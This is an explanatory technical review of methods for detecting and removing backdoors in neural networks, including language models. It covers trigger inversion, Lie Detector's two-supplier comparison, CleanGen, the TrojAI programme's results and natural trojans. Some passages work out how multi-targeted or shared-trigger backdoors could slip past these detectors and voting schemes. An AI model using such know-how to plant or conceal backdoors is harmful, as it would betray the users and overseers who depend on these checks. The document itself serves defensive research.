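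Popovic and colleagues also tested all-to-all attacks, in which each true class has its own target. They searched for the trigger using images of one true class at a time, so that it again had a single target. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC was 1 on each of three datasets for two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image.

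A customer can't tell from a perfect AUC where to set the threshold. Popovic and colleagues used 95 per cent as their standard. For one of the all-to-all attacks on traffic signs, the average score was 59.3 per cent for backdoored networks and 10.2 per cent for clean ones. The two groups are easy to tell apart, but a threshold of 95 per cent would miss many of the backdoors. A customer with one suspect network and no others for comparison would have to choose the threshold in advance.

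Searching each pair of true class and target class also takes longer. A network with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs. Popovic and colleagues needed about a minute to search for a patch in a traffic-sign network. At that rate, searching every pair would take about 30 hours on one processor, though the customer could run the searches in parallel.

The method can also find patterns that no attacker planted. The digit networks in one competition had patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, large enough to redraw part of a digit. When Popovic and colleagues named the wrong target class for one of these networks, they always named 8, because a patch can easily make another digit look like an 8. The method also works only if the customer includes the right kind of trigger in the search. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone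 updates it.

More triggers in one network don't always make detection harder. Popovic and colleagues found that their comparison detectors mostly improved as the number of triggers increased, in tests against an attack that generates several triggers for different target classes. They suggest that more triggers give a detector more chances to find one. This can be consistent with the 2019 results if the additional target classes were still a small enough minority to stand out.

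### One target class in each network

A multi-targeted backdoor across several networks should be easier to detect than a backdoor with several targets in one network. Suppose network A has the mask sizes from the first example, with 18 for "stop", and network B has similar sizes but with the small mask for "left turn". The outlier test would flag "stop" in network A and "left turn" in network B.

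This is an inference from how the attack and the test work, not an experimental result for a shared trigger. The closest test seems to be Popovic and colleagues' test on Kwon's 2022 selective attack, in which each network responds to a trigger in a different position. *DeBackdoor* and the detectors used for comparison were all effective. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to each network having a small patch as its trigger and a single target class. The same is true of each network in the 2020 attack, so a shared position should make no difference to a detector that examines one network at a time.

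The outlier test can never flag a network with two classes, such as a spam filter. Both mask sizes are equally far from the median, and that distance is also the MAD, so both classes always have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. This is true even if one mask covers a single pixel and the other covers the whole image. A detector that measures how well each trigger works doesn't have this limitation.

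A backdoor in a pre-trained model can also make nearly every class of a downstream network a target, as Shen and colleagues showed with BERT on AG News. A similar backdoor in an image network would leave Neural Cleanse almost no clean classes for comparison.

### Testing the recovered triggers on other networks

If several networks have backdoors, the defender can check whether they share a trigger by applying the trigger recovered from each network to the others. Comparing the recovered triggers by eye is unreliable because they can differ in size and even position from the attacker's.

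Let T_i be the trigger the defender recovered from network i. The defender adds it to clean images and runs them through network j. For each class c, they take the images whose true class is not c and measure the share that network j assigns to c. The score for the pair (i, j) is the highest of these shares. Four networks require only 12 such tests, and each test just involves running a set of images through a network. If the networks take images of different sizes, the defender must rescale the trigger.

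The defender should also try the trigger on a clean network for the same task, because some patterns change the answers of any network. The table shows how to interpret the results for a trigger recovered from road-sign network A.

| Likely explanation | Network A | Network B | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-targeted backdoor | "stop" | "left turn" | mostly correct |
| Shared trigger, same target class | "stop" | "stop" | mostly correct |
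| Pattern that resembles a stop sign | "stop" | "stop" | "stop" |
| Backdoor in A only | "stop" | mostly correct | mostly correct |

A negative result is less informative than a positive one because the search may have removed pixels that network B needs but network A doesn't. In the face recogniser for 65 people, the recovered trigger covered only about 171 of the original 576 pixels, and another network trained with the full square might not respond to it. The defender should therefore also test the trigger from B on A, and repeat the searches from different starting points. They can also search for one trigger using both networks at once.

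If the networks have the same list of classes, a pattern that causes different wrong outputs in each is especially strong evidence of a planted trigger. Two clean digit networks might both classify images with the same patch as "8", because the patch makes other digits look like an 8. It would be much harder to explain why one small pattern makes network A classify nearly every sign as a stop sign and network B classify nearly every sign as a left-turn sign, unless someone had trained them that way.

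## Comparing networks from two suppliers: Lie Detector

A customer who orders the same network from two suppliers can compare the two while searching for a trigger. If only one of them has a backdoor, the trigger should change that network's behaviour far more than the other's. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a detection method in *Lie Detector*. They compare the customer to a police officer who questions two suspects and looks for inconsistencies.

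The customer lacks the computing power to train the network, so they send a clean dataset, a network design and the training settings to two independent suppliers. Wang and colleagues assume that these suppliers are "semi-honest". A semi-honest supplier delivers a working network and does not interfere with the customer's tests, but it may secretly poison the training data or alter the weights. It also doesn't know which detection method the customer will use. The customer cannot watch the training and has no network known to be clean.

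### Centered kernel alignment

Wang and colleagues compare the two networks' activations, the numbers that a layer computes for an input. They don't compare the networks' answers because a model that describes pictures in sentences has no short list of classes. Comparing the activations directly would be useless, because two networks can store the same information in different neurons or have different numbers of neurons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for neural networks, instead compares how each network groups the same set of inputs.

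Suppose the customer runs n images through both networks. Let A be the table of activations from one network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The product AAᵀ is an n-by-n table in which a large entry means that two images have similar activations. Its size depends only on the number of images, so the customer can compare networks of different designs. The customer then centres the table, which removes the effect of the average activation:

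K = H A Aᵀ H, where H = I − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. With K_1 for the first network and K_2 for the second,

CKA = tr(K_1 K_2) / (‖K_1‖ ‖K_2‖)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

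Suppose each network computes only one number per image, and the images are two stop signs followed by two speed-limit signs. CKA is then the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. If the first network's activations are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the second network could compare with it in these ways:

| Second network's activations | CKA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 1 | Same groups on a different scale |
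| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0.8 | Same groups, but with differences inside each |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | Groups that have nothing to do with the kind of sign |

A backdoor probably lowers CKA because the trigger moves all images towards the same activations. The backdoored network then no longer groups them by the kind of sign, while a clean network still does. Wang and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in the deepest of the four layers they measured, and they used that layer for detection. In the image classifier ResNet-18, CKA in this layer was 0.872 for clean networks and 0.427 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.974 and 0.945 in the first layer.

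### Searching for a sticker that separates the networks

The search uses a mask m and a pattern p to describe a sticker, as Neural Cleanse does. In words, the customer looks for a sticker that minimises

α · CKA + β · Σ ℓ(T(x), c; θ) + λ(|m| + |p|)

The first term favours a sticker that makes the two networks' activations less alike. The second favours one that makes the suspect network output class c, and the third keeps the sticker small and faint. The constants α, β and λ balance the three terms. The search uses about 1,000 clean images.

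This formula follows Wang and colleagues' explanation rather than their printed equation. The printed equation minimises 1 − CKA, which would make the networks more alike, and puts a minus sign in front of the classification loss. These are probably misprints, but anyone reproducing the method first has to decide which signs are correct.

The second term differs for other kinds of network. For CLIP, which matches pictures with text, it measures the similarity of representations. For a model that writes text, the equation compares each token with the attacker's intended output, which a customer would not normally know.

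### Telling a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation

Clean networks also have weaknesses that a chosen pattern can exploit, and these are not exactly the same in any two networks, so a sticker that separates the networks does not prove that either has a backdoor. The customer therefore fine-tunes each network on 10 per cent of the clean dataset and measures how often the recovered sticker works before and after. If the sticker's success rate on a network falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method classifies that network as backdoored, because clean training should weaken a backdoor but leave ordinary weaknesses largely in place.

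In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the search alone flagged between 10 and 30 per cent of clean networks in six setups. With the fine-tuning test added, it flagged no clean networks and still detected 90 to 100 per cent of the backdoored ones.

However, backdoors often survive fine-tuning. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the original triggers in the four BadNets networks by less than 7 points, so all four would pass as clean under the 20-point rule. A network with Cui and colleagues' aligned trigger would also pass, because clean training on the same task did not weaken that trigger. The test could still work if the recovered sticker is more fragile than the attacker's trigger. But even an attacker who doesn't know about Lie Detector has good reason to make a backdoor survive fine-tuning, because customers often fine-tune the networks they buy.

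### Detection rates

Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each attack. For CLIP and for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, they tested ten of each. Unless they specified otherwise, the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training data. The attacks on ResNet-18 were BadNets, Blended and ISSBA. Blended spreads a faint pattern over the image, and ISSBA makes a different invisible trigger for each image. They also used BadNets and Blended on CLIP, along with BadCLIP, an attack designed for it. On LLaVA they used TrojanVLM and Shadowcast.

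The table shows the range of results across these attacks. It compares Lie Detector with DECREE on ResNet-18 and with SEER on the other models. Both are earlier detectors that also search for triggers.

| Network and dataset | Earlier method: detected | Lie Detector: detected | Lie Detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90–97.5% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 92.5–97.5% | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
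| CLIP, Caltech 101 | 90–100% | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 87.5–95% | 90–95% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 80–85% | 92.5–95% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA, Flickr-30K | 80% | 90% | 5–10% |

Wang and colleagues first reported gains over earlier methods of 5.4 per cent for supervised learning, 1.6 per cent for the group that includes CLIP and 11.9 per cent for models that generate text. Their NeurIPS version changes these to 4.4, 1.7 and 10.6 per cent. The last figure matches the gap between the average detection rates on LLaVA, which were 91.9 per cent for Lie Detector and 81.3 per cent for SEER.

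Neural Cleanse detected 87.5 per cent of the BadNets networks on CIFAR-10, but only 30 per cent of the Blended networks and 25 per cent of the ISSBA networks. The two low rates fit its known difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image. Lie Detector's strong result on ISSBA is harder to explain, since it also searches for one sticker that works on every image. Its search may find another pattern that activates the same backdoor, as Neural Cleanse did with the Trojan networks.

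The samples are small, so a method that raises no false alarms on 20 clean networks could still have a false alarm rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The backdoors may also have been easier to detect than an attacker's would be. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that methods based on trigger inversion had much more difficulty detecting backdoors when the attacker had trained them more gently or more aggressively than is usual in benchmarks.

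### When both networks have a backdoor

Wang and colleagues list two backdoored networks as a possible outcome, but they report no test in which both share a trigger. A shared trigger's effect on the method would depend on the target classes.

Two unrelated backdoors should cause little trouble for the comparison. The sticker that makes network A output "stop" barely affects B, so B serves as a clean reference for A's trigger, and A for B's.

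If the two networks share both the trigger and the target class, they both label the stickered sign "stop", and comparing their answers gives no warning. This can happen even if the suppliers are honest, because a poisoned dataset from the customer would give both networks the same target class. The fine-tuning test would also use data from that dataset, and the poisoned samples could keep the backdoor working. The method would then classify the backdoor as an ordinary weakness.

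With a multi-targeted backdoor, A outputs "stop" and B outputs "left turn" on nearly every triggered image. CKA may not detect this difference because it doesn't use labels. Suppose B were a copy of A in which someone had swapped the labels "stop" and "left turn" in the final layer. The two networks' activations before that layer would be identical, so CKA would be 1, even though the networks would classify every stop sign differently. Separately trained networks wouldn't match so exactly, but their activations could still change in similar ways when the trigger is present.

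The search might succeed in either case, because its second term needs only one network. But without a useful signal from CKA, Lie Detector works much like Neural Cleanse, and the customer loses the benefit of using two suppliers.

To look for a multi-targeted backdoor directly, the customer could search for one sticker that gives two different answers. For each pair of different classes c_1 and c_2, they would minimise

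Σ ℓ(T(x), c_1; θ_1) + Σ ℓ(T(x), c_2; θ_2) + λ|m|

A small sticker that makes the first network output one chosen class and the second network output a different chosen class for most images would be strong evidence of a multi-targeted backdoor. Two networks with ten classes have 90 such pairs to try. The customer could save time by first running Neural Cleanse on each network and trying only the classes with unusually small masks. This search follows from the definition of the attack, but it is not part of Lie Detector.

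### How often four clean networks give four different answers

An operator who runs several networks side by side can also look for a multi-targeted backdoor while the networks are in use. In the road-sign example, networks A, B, C and D give four different answers to the same stickered sign. Clean networks would rarely do this, because at least three of the four answers must be wrong.

If each network is wrong on a share e of clean inputs, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

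4e³(1 − e) + e⁴

The first part covers the four ways exactly three networks can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all four are wrong. The table gives the results for the error rates in the 2020 experiment, 2.82 per cent on MNIST and 8.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, along with the limits for two and three networks for comparison.

| Number of networks | Fewest that must be wrong | Limit at 2.82% error | Limit at 8.9% error |
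|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5.6% | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.23% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.009% | 0.26% |

These are upper limits, because networks may give the same wrong answer. If three networks each output one of the nine wrong digits at random, all three outputs would differ 69 per cent of the time.

A multi-targeted trigger that always works produces four different answers every time, and a less reliable one still does so often. The yellow square has a success rate of 90.3 per cent, so if failures are independent, all four networks give their target classes for only about 66 per cent of signs. But if the trigger fails on one network, which then correctly outputs "speed limit", the four answers still differ. Including these cases raises the share of signs with four different answers to about 95 per cent.

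Flagging only complete disagreement therefore causes few false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a perfectly reliable trigger. In a million images, the operator would flag all 100 with triggers, plus at most about 88 clean ones at an error rate of 2.82 per cent, or about 2,600 at 8.9 per cent. The operator could also flag every image on which any two networks disagree, but at the lower error rate that could mean checking nearly 11 per cent of all clean images.

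Errors are not independent in practice. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is likely to mislead all four networks. Without assuming independence, the rate of four different answers is at most 4e/3, because the networks make an average of 4e errors per image and each flagged image accounts for at least three of them. This gives 3.8 per cent at the lower error rate and 11.9 per cent at the higher one. The true rate is probably much lower, because networks that misclassify the same image often give the same wrong answer, and an image that all four label "9" is not flagged. The operator can measure the rate by running the four networks on ordinary test images.

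The test also requires someone to see all four outputs for the same input. Four vehicles from different companies may read the same sign without anyone comparing the results. The networks need comparable lists of at least four classes, which rules out two-class spam filters. Unlike Lie Detector's search, the test finds nothing until an attacker uses the trigger.

### Majority votes

An operator can also let the networks vote. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) recommends this as a practical defence. A customer orders networks from suppliers that don't cooperate with each other, or downloads pre-trained models from different sources, and accepts an answer only if most networks give it. According to the review, even if several networks have backdoors, they are unlikely to have the same trigger. An attack that uses one trigger for several networks violates this assumption.

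The effect on the vote depends on the target classes. The table shows the votes for a speed-limit sign with the sticker, assuming that every backdoor works and every clean network is correct.

| Networks | Same target class | Different target classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 backdoored | "stop" 4 | four answers with 1 vote each |
| 2 backdoored, 2 clean | "stop" 2, "speed limit" 2 | "speed limit" 2, two wrong answers with 1 vote each |
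| 4 backdoored, 3 clean | "stop" 4, "speed limit" 3 | "speed limit" 3, four wrong answers with 1 vote each |

With a common target class, the attacker wins the vote by controlling more than half of the networks. If they control all four, the operator gets a wrong answer that looks reliable because it is unanimous. With different target classes, each wrong answer gets only one vote, so two clean networks are enough to give the correct answer the most votes. An operator who requires more than half of the votes would still get no answer in the last row, because "speed limit" has only three out of seven.

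A multi-targeted backdoor is therefore a poor way to make a group of voting networks choose a particular wrong class. It can still prevent them from reaching a decision, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a vehicle to stop or hand control to its driver.

Some defences create the voters by dividing the training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits a dataset into separate parts and trains one network on each. A poisoned sample is in only one part, so ten poisoned samples can change at most ten votes. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) trains one network for each data contributor, so an attacker's false labels affect only the vote of the network trained on their data. An attacker who contributes under several names could still affect several votes. Neither method helps if the attacker trains all the networks.

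Voting can help even when errors are correlated. Software engineers have long used a similar method, N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run at once and vote on the result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested it on AI-written programs from 69 combinations of coding system, model and programming language. Majority voting made the results more reliable even though the programs' faults were correlated. The faults in that study were accidental, however, and an attacker can make every network fail on the same input.

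### Comparing language models token by token

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares a suspect language model with a reference model as the suspect model generates text. For each token, it divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. If the ratio is 20 or more, it discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead.

This reduced the success rates of five attacks from 20–77 per cent to 0–3 per cent. Generating text took 1.3 times as long on average. The reference model may have its own backdoor, but Li and colleagues require that it come from a different attacker.

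Suppose the suspect and reference models have the same trigger and target output, and give that output's first token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96. The ratio is about 1, so CleanGen keeps the token. If the target outputs differ, the reference model might give the suspect's token a probability of only 0.001. The ratio is then 980, and CleanGen discards the token. But the trigger is still in the input, so the reference model's replacement is likely to come from its own target output, which is also wrong.

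A clean reference model also has limits. Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. That is likely for a strange fixed phrase but less so for a wrong label such as "negative" in a film review. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), CleanGen reduced the attack success rate to zero when the target was a fixed sequence, but left it between 70 and 72.4 per cent when the attack switched labels. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used a clean reference model to reduce the success rates of three attacks to zero, from a range of 89.95 to 99.55 per cent. The paper limits this conclusion to users who have a trusted reference model for the same task.

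### Reference networks that the tester trains

The safest reference is one the attacker could not have tampered with. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) trains a separate classifier on the customer's validation data and compares its outputs with the suspect network's. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) train a set of reference networks instead of one. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a network from a supplier while posing as an ordinary customer. The authority knows the clean dataset and the training settings, so it can train its own versions of the network.

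One method for detecting semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is an unfamiliar kind of input instead of a sticker, compares the supplier's network with networks trained by the authority. For example, an attacker could add pictures of an unrelated object to the training data and label them all "ship". The authority trains 14 clean networks and 14 backdoored ones, then measures the median distance from the supplier's network to the clean ones. It classifies the supplier's network as backdoored if this median exceeds the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored networks.

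Berta and colleagues measured accuracy with Youden's J, the share of backdoored networks detected plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their method scored 0.86, misclassifying two of 28 networks. It scored 1 when they trained the networks to resist small changes to the input, so they advise the authority to request this kind of training. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers as Neural Cleanse does, scored at most 0.36 on the same task.

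Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure after comparing many measures on some of the same networks, which may have made these results look slightly better than they should. But the measure also worked on three other network designs, with scores of 1, 1 and 0.86.

A trigger shared by several suppliers should not weaken this test, because the reference networks come from the authority, but Berta and colleagues did not test that case. A customer who can't afford to train one network also can't afford to train 28. An authority could pay for the training on behalf of many customers and choose a small task for the test. But a clean result applies only to the network the authority ordered, so a supplier could still put backdoors in the networks it sells to selected customers.

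## Screening large collections of networks: the TrojAI programme

Berta and colleagues' consumer authority trains 28 reference networks to judge one supplier, whereas the TrojAI programme worked with thousands. For rounds held between June 2020 and December 2024, its test team built 19,264 networks, put backdoors in about half of them, and challenged research groups to tell which were which. IARPA, the American intelligence agency that ran the programme, wanted software that could detect a backdoor quickly and accurately before anyone used the network. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, calls backdoors "trojans".

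### How the rounds worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In a typical detection round, research teams received a training set of networks labelled to show which were backdoored. They submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on a hidden test set using machines without internet access. NIST also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had adapted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. The first round had 1,000 networks for training, 100 for testing and 100 in the holdout set.

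The early networks classified road signs, and the trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign. Later triggers could be a colour filter over the whole picture, or a polygon that worked only in one position. In networks that locate objects in photographs, a trigger could make the network miss a single zebra. In LavaWorld, a simple computer game, a trained player had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger made it step in. One backdoored language model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

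The test team also had to make sure that the networks were accurate. If the backdoored networks had been less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could have scored well by recognising poor training. The team left another 28,235 networks out of the rounds because they missed the accuracy requirement or weren't needed.

For each network, a detector gave a probability p that it had a backdoor. The programme first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, averaged over the networks:

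backdoored network: −ln p

clean network: −ln(1 − p)

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693, and the target in early rounds was half of that. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean network a 0.99 probability of containing a backdoor incurs a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.92 for a probability of 0.60, although a user who flagged everything above 0.5 would be wrong in both cases. In August 2020, one detector had an AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 0.5. Teams learned to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, and the programme later made AUC its main score because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

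### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored networks, without running the networks on any input. A team at the International Computer Science Institute calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values of the weight matrix. They then trained an ordinary classifier to recognise backdoored networks from these statistics.

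This was fast and often accurate. The AUC was at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 for network-traffic classifiers. In six of the rounds, checking all the networks took less than an hour in total. Object detection took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features from those networks.

Another team applied logistic regression directly to the weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes where the weights are stored but not the network's outputs. Networks trained from different random starting points have no common neuron order, so the same position in their weight tables can hold unrelated numbers. The team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit networks trained from scratch.

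Sorting also discards each weight's original position. This hardly matters when the positions carry no information, but networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model keep roughly the same neuron order. For one such group of road-sign networks, sorting reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

With fine-tuned networks, a detector can also subtract the weights of the original pre-trained model and examine only what changed. This could fail badly for a backdoor inherited from that model. Write the weights of downstream network k as

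θ_k = θ_0 + Δ_k

where θ_0 is the pre-trained model and Δ_k is the change from fine-tuning. If the attacker put the backdoor in θ_0, subtracting θ_0 removes most of the evidence from every downstream network at once. The method suits an attacker who adds the backdoor during fine-tuning, as the TrojAI test team did when it started from published models.

When the team from the International Computer Science Institute kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the networks grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, which stand out less than the larger changes a small network needs. But the networks also differed in design, and larger ones gave the classifier more features to learn from the same number of examples, so size may not be the only cause.

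### Trigger inversion, round by round

Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, doesn't in principle need a large training set of other networks, but it has to search each suspect network separately. The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. A dash means their main results for that approach don't cover the round.

| Networks tested | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
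|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text networks, four rounds, 2021 | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Text networks, three tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LavaWorld with random lava, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
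| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends on the networks being otherwise similar. In August 2022, all the networks came from two designs and one dataset, so a backdoor was one of the few things that made their weights differ. The February 2023 round used three designs and several datasets, so the weights differed for many reasons unrelated to backdoors, and the logistic regression method scored no better than 0.56. Trigger inversion still reached 0.93, because it tests how a pattern affects the network's output.

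Inversion was slow on object detectors because they propose and label many boxes in each picture, so a search has to consider many combinations of box, true class and target class. Existing methods, including Neural Cleanse, would have needed an average of 50 hours per network, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few minutes by picking the most suspicious pairs of classes and then concentrating on the boxes that responded most.

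The two LavaWorld scores are weaker evidence for inversion than they look, because they appear to come from a method that doesn't reconstruct a trigger. The method measures how a player's choices respond to small changes in ordinary scenes. Seeing lava ahead makes a clean player less likely to move forward, but it may not have that effect on a backdoored one.

Neither approach did well on network traffic, where the attacker had labelled the poisoned samples correctly and could change only the part of each packet that carries data.

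Backdoors that work only some of the time should be especially hard to detect by inversion. In object detectors, the search often recovered a trigger that worked on only 50 to 70 per cent of images, even when the original was more reliable. Clean object detectors have accidental weaknesses that also work more than half the time, so the two ranges overlap. The Purdue and Massachusetts team therefore also measured how confident the network was in each changed box. If the attacker's own trigger worked only half the time, its success rate would be even less useful for telling a backdoored detector from a clean one.

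### Detectors that learned the test

A detector trained on one collection of networks may learn features specific to that collection. To measure this, the test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. Some detectors did well on their own round and poorly elsewhere. One team's later submissions worked on a wider range of rounds than its earlier submissions did, so the problem could be reduced.

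The test team also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round. Several early submissions from a group that included Purdue did very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden sets. The group's next submission did worse on the training networks and better on the hidden ones, which suggests it relied less on memorised details. Test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have adapted their detectors to the test set.

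The hidden sets still cover very few of the networks an attacker could build. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues put the number of possible combinations of settings at about 900 million, and the analysis used about 300 networks. Its results suggest a single trigger was harder to detect than several in the same network, at least for the group that included Purdue. A multi-targeted attack like Kwon and colleagues' puts only one trigger in each network.

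The share of backdoored networks in the rounds was also far higher than a user should expect in a public repository. This doesn't affect AUC, but it greatly affects how often an alarm is right. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of backdoored networks and 5 per cent of clean ones:

| Collection | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
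| 1,000 networks, 500 backdoored | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100,000 networks, 100 backdoored | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. The final report proposes screening networks by weight analysis and then verifying the suspicious ones by trigger inversion. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 81 backdoored and about 250 clean networks would remain flagged, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The combination finds fewer backdoors than the first detector alone, and the alarms would become less accurate if both detectors tended to flag the same clean networks.

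Reese and colleagues say that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors could have missed triggers unlike those in the TrojAI rounds.

### Natural trojans

Some false alarms are caused by real weaknesses that nobody planted. A network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit this. The programme calls such weaknesses natural trojans.

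Ex-Ray, a method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, tries to separate them from planted backdoors. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a network classify left-turn signs as right-turn signs. The method has three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons in a late layer that distinguishes the two classes. Giving a left-turn sign the activations of a right-turn sign in these neurons should make the network answer "right turn", and the reverse exchange should make it answer "left turn".
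2. Find the corresponding set for left-turn signs with and without the recovered pattern.
3. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates a real difference between the signs, such as the direction of the arrow, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and that of another inversion method, ABS, by 17 to 41 per cent. A user may still want to know about the patterns it filters out, because a natural trojan can cause the same wrong answer as a planted one.

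An attacker can also choose an everyday object as the trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians and has learned to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. A network could learn the same rule by accident if its training photographs happened to contain many civilians wearing such patches. The finished network might not show whether the rule was planted or learned by accident.

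Natural trojans matter for shared triggers because networks trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut. One such shortcut is Khaddaj and colleagues' example of antlers, which make networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". If a defender recovers a pattern from one network and finds that it also works on another, the cause may be the networks' similar training data rather than an attacker.

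Even different wrong answers don't rule this out if the networks have different tasks. Suppose two developers use the same photographs of cows on grass, one to train a network to name the animal and the other to train a network to classify it as wild or domestic. Given a picture of a wolf on grass, the first network might answer "cow" and the second "domestic". This looks like a multi-targeted backdoor, but both answers are correct labels for a cow.

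A defender who has the training data can train a new network on it. If the new network also responds to the pattern, the weakness comes from the data, and the defender still has to find out whether someone poisoned the data. If only the supplier's networks respond, the supplier's training is the most likely cause.

### Each network judged alone

A TrojAI detector outputs a single number for each network, the probability that it has a backdoor. It can reach an AUC of 1.00 without identifying any trigger or showing whether two backdoored networks share one.

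In their chapter on removing backdoors, Reese and colleagues state that no two backdoored models share a trigger. This describes many attacks reasonably well, but it excludes the multi-targeted attack by assumption. It also conflicts with one of the programme's own experiments, in which a team testing weight analysis trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST using only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. Many of the backdoored networks must therefore have had the same trigger.

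The team used these networks to test whether a detector trained on one trigger would recognise the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was as high as 0.99. This helps a defender who doesn't know what trigger to expect. But it also suggests the detector relied on features common to both kinds of backdoor, which would not help it tell a checkerboard network from a watermark network. The team scored each network only as clean or backdoored.

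The same networks could be used to test whether a detector can link networks that share a trigger. Researchers would label each pair of backdoored networks as "same trigger" or "different triggers", recover a trigger from each network and try it on the others. With 200 backdoored networks there would be 19,900 pairs and 39,800 tests, since each pair has two triggers to try. The detector's score would be its AUC over the pairs. To include multi-targeted backdoors, the researchers would have to vary the target class independently of the trigger, so that a detector couldn't link networks just by their wrong answers.

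### Removing a backdoor

In its second phase, from 2022, the programme also looked for ways to remove backdoors without discarding the network. It scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × A_after / A_before

Here S is the attack success rate and A is clean accuracy. A perfect method would score 1. For a clean network the first factor is fixed at 1, so the score falls only if the method damages the network.

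The best results for image classifiers came from a method that corrects a network's activations while it runs. An additional network, trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks, compares each input's activations with those of 300 reference images. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for removing weights. The backdoor remains in the original weights, so the protection lasts only while the correction is running.

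Another method, selective amnesia, trains the network on clean images with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with correct labels. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, also favoured distillation into a smaller network. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quoted him as calling distillation "pretty reliable" for removing "some of the triggers".

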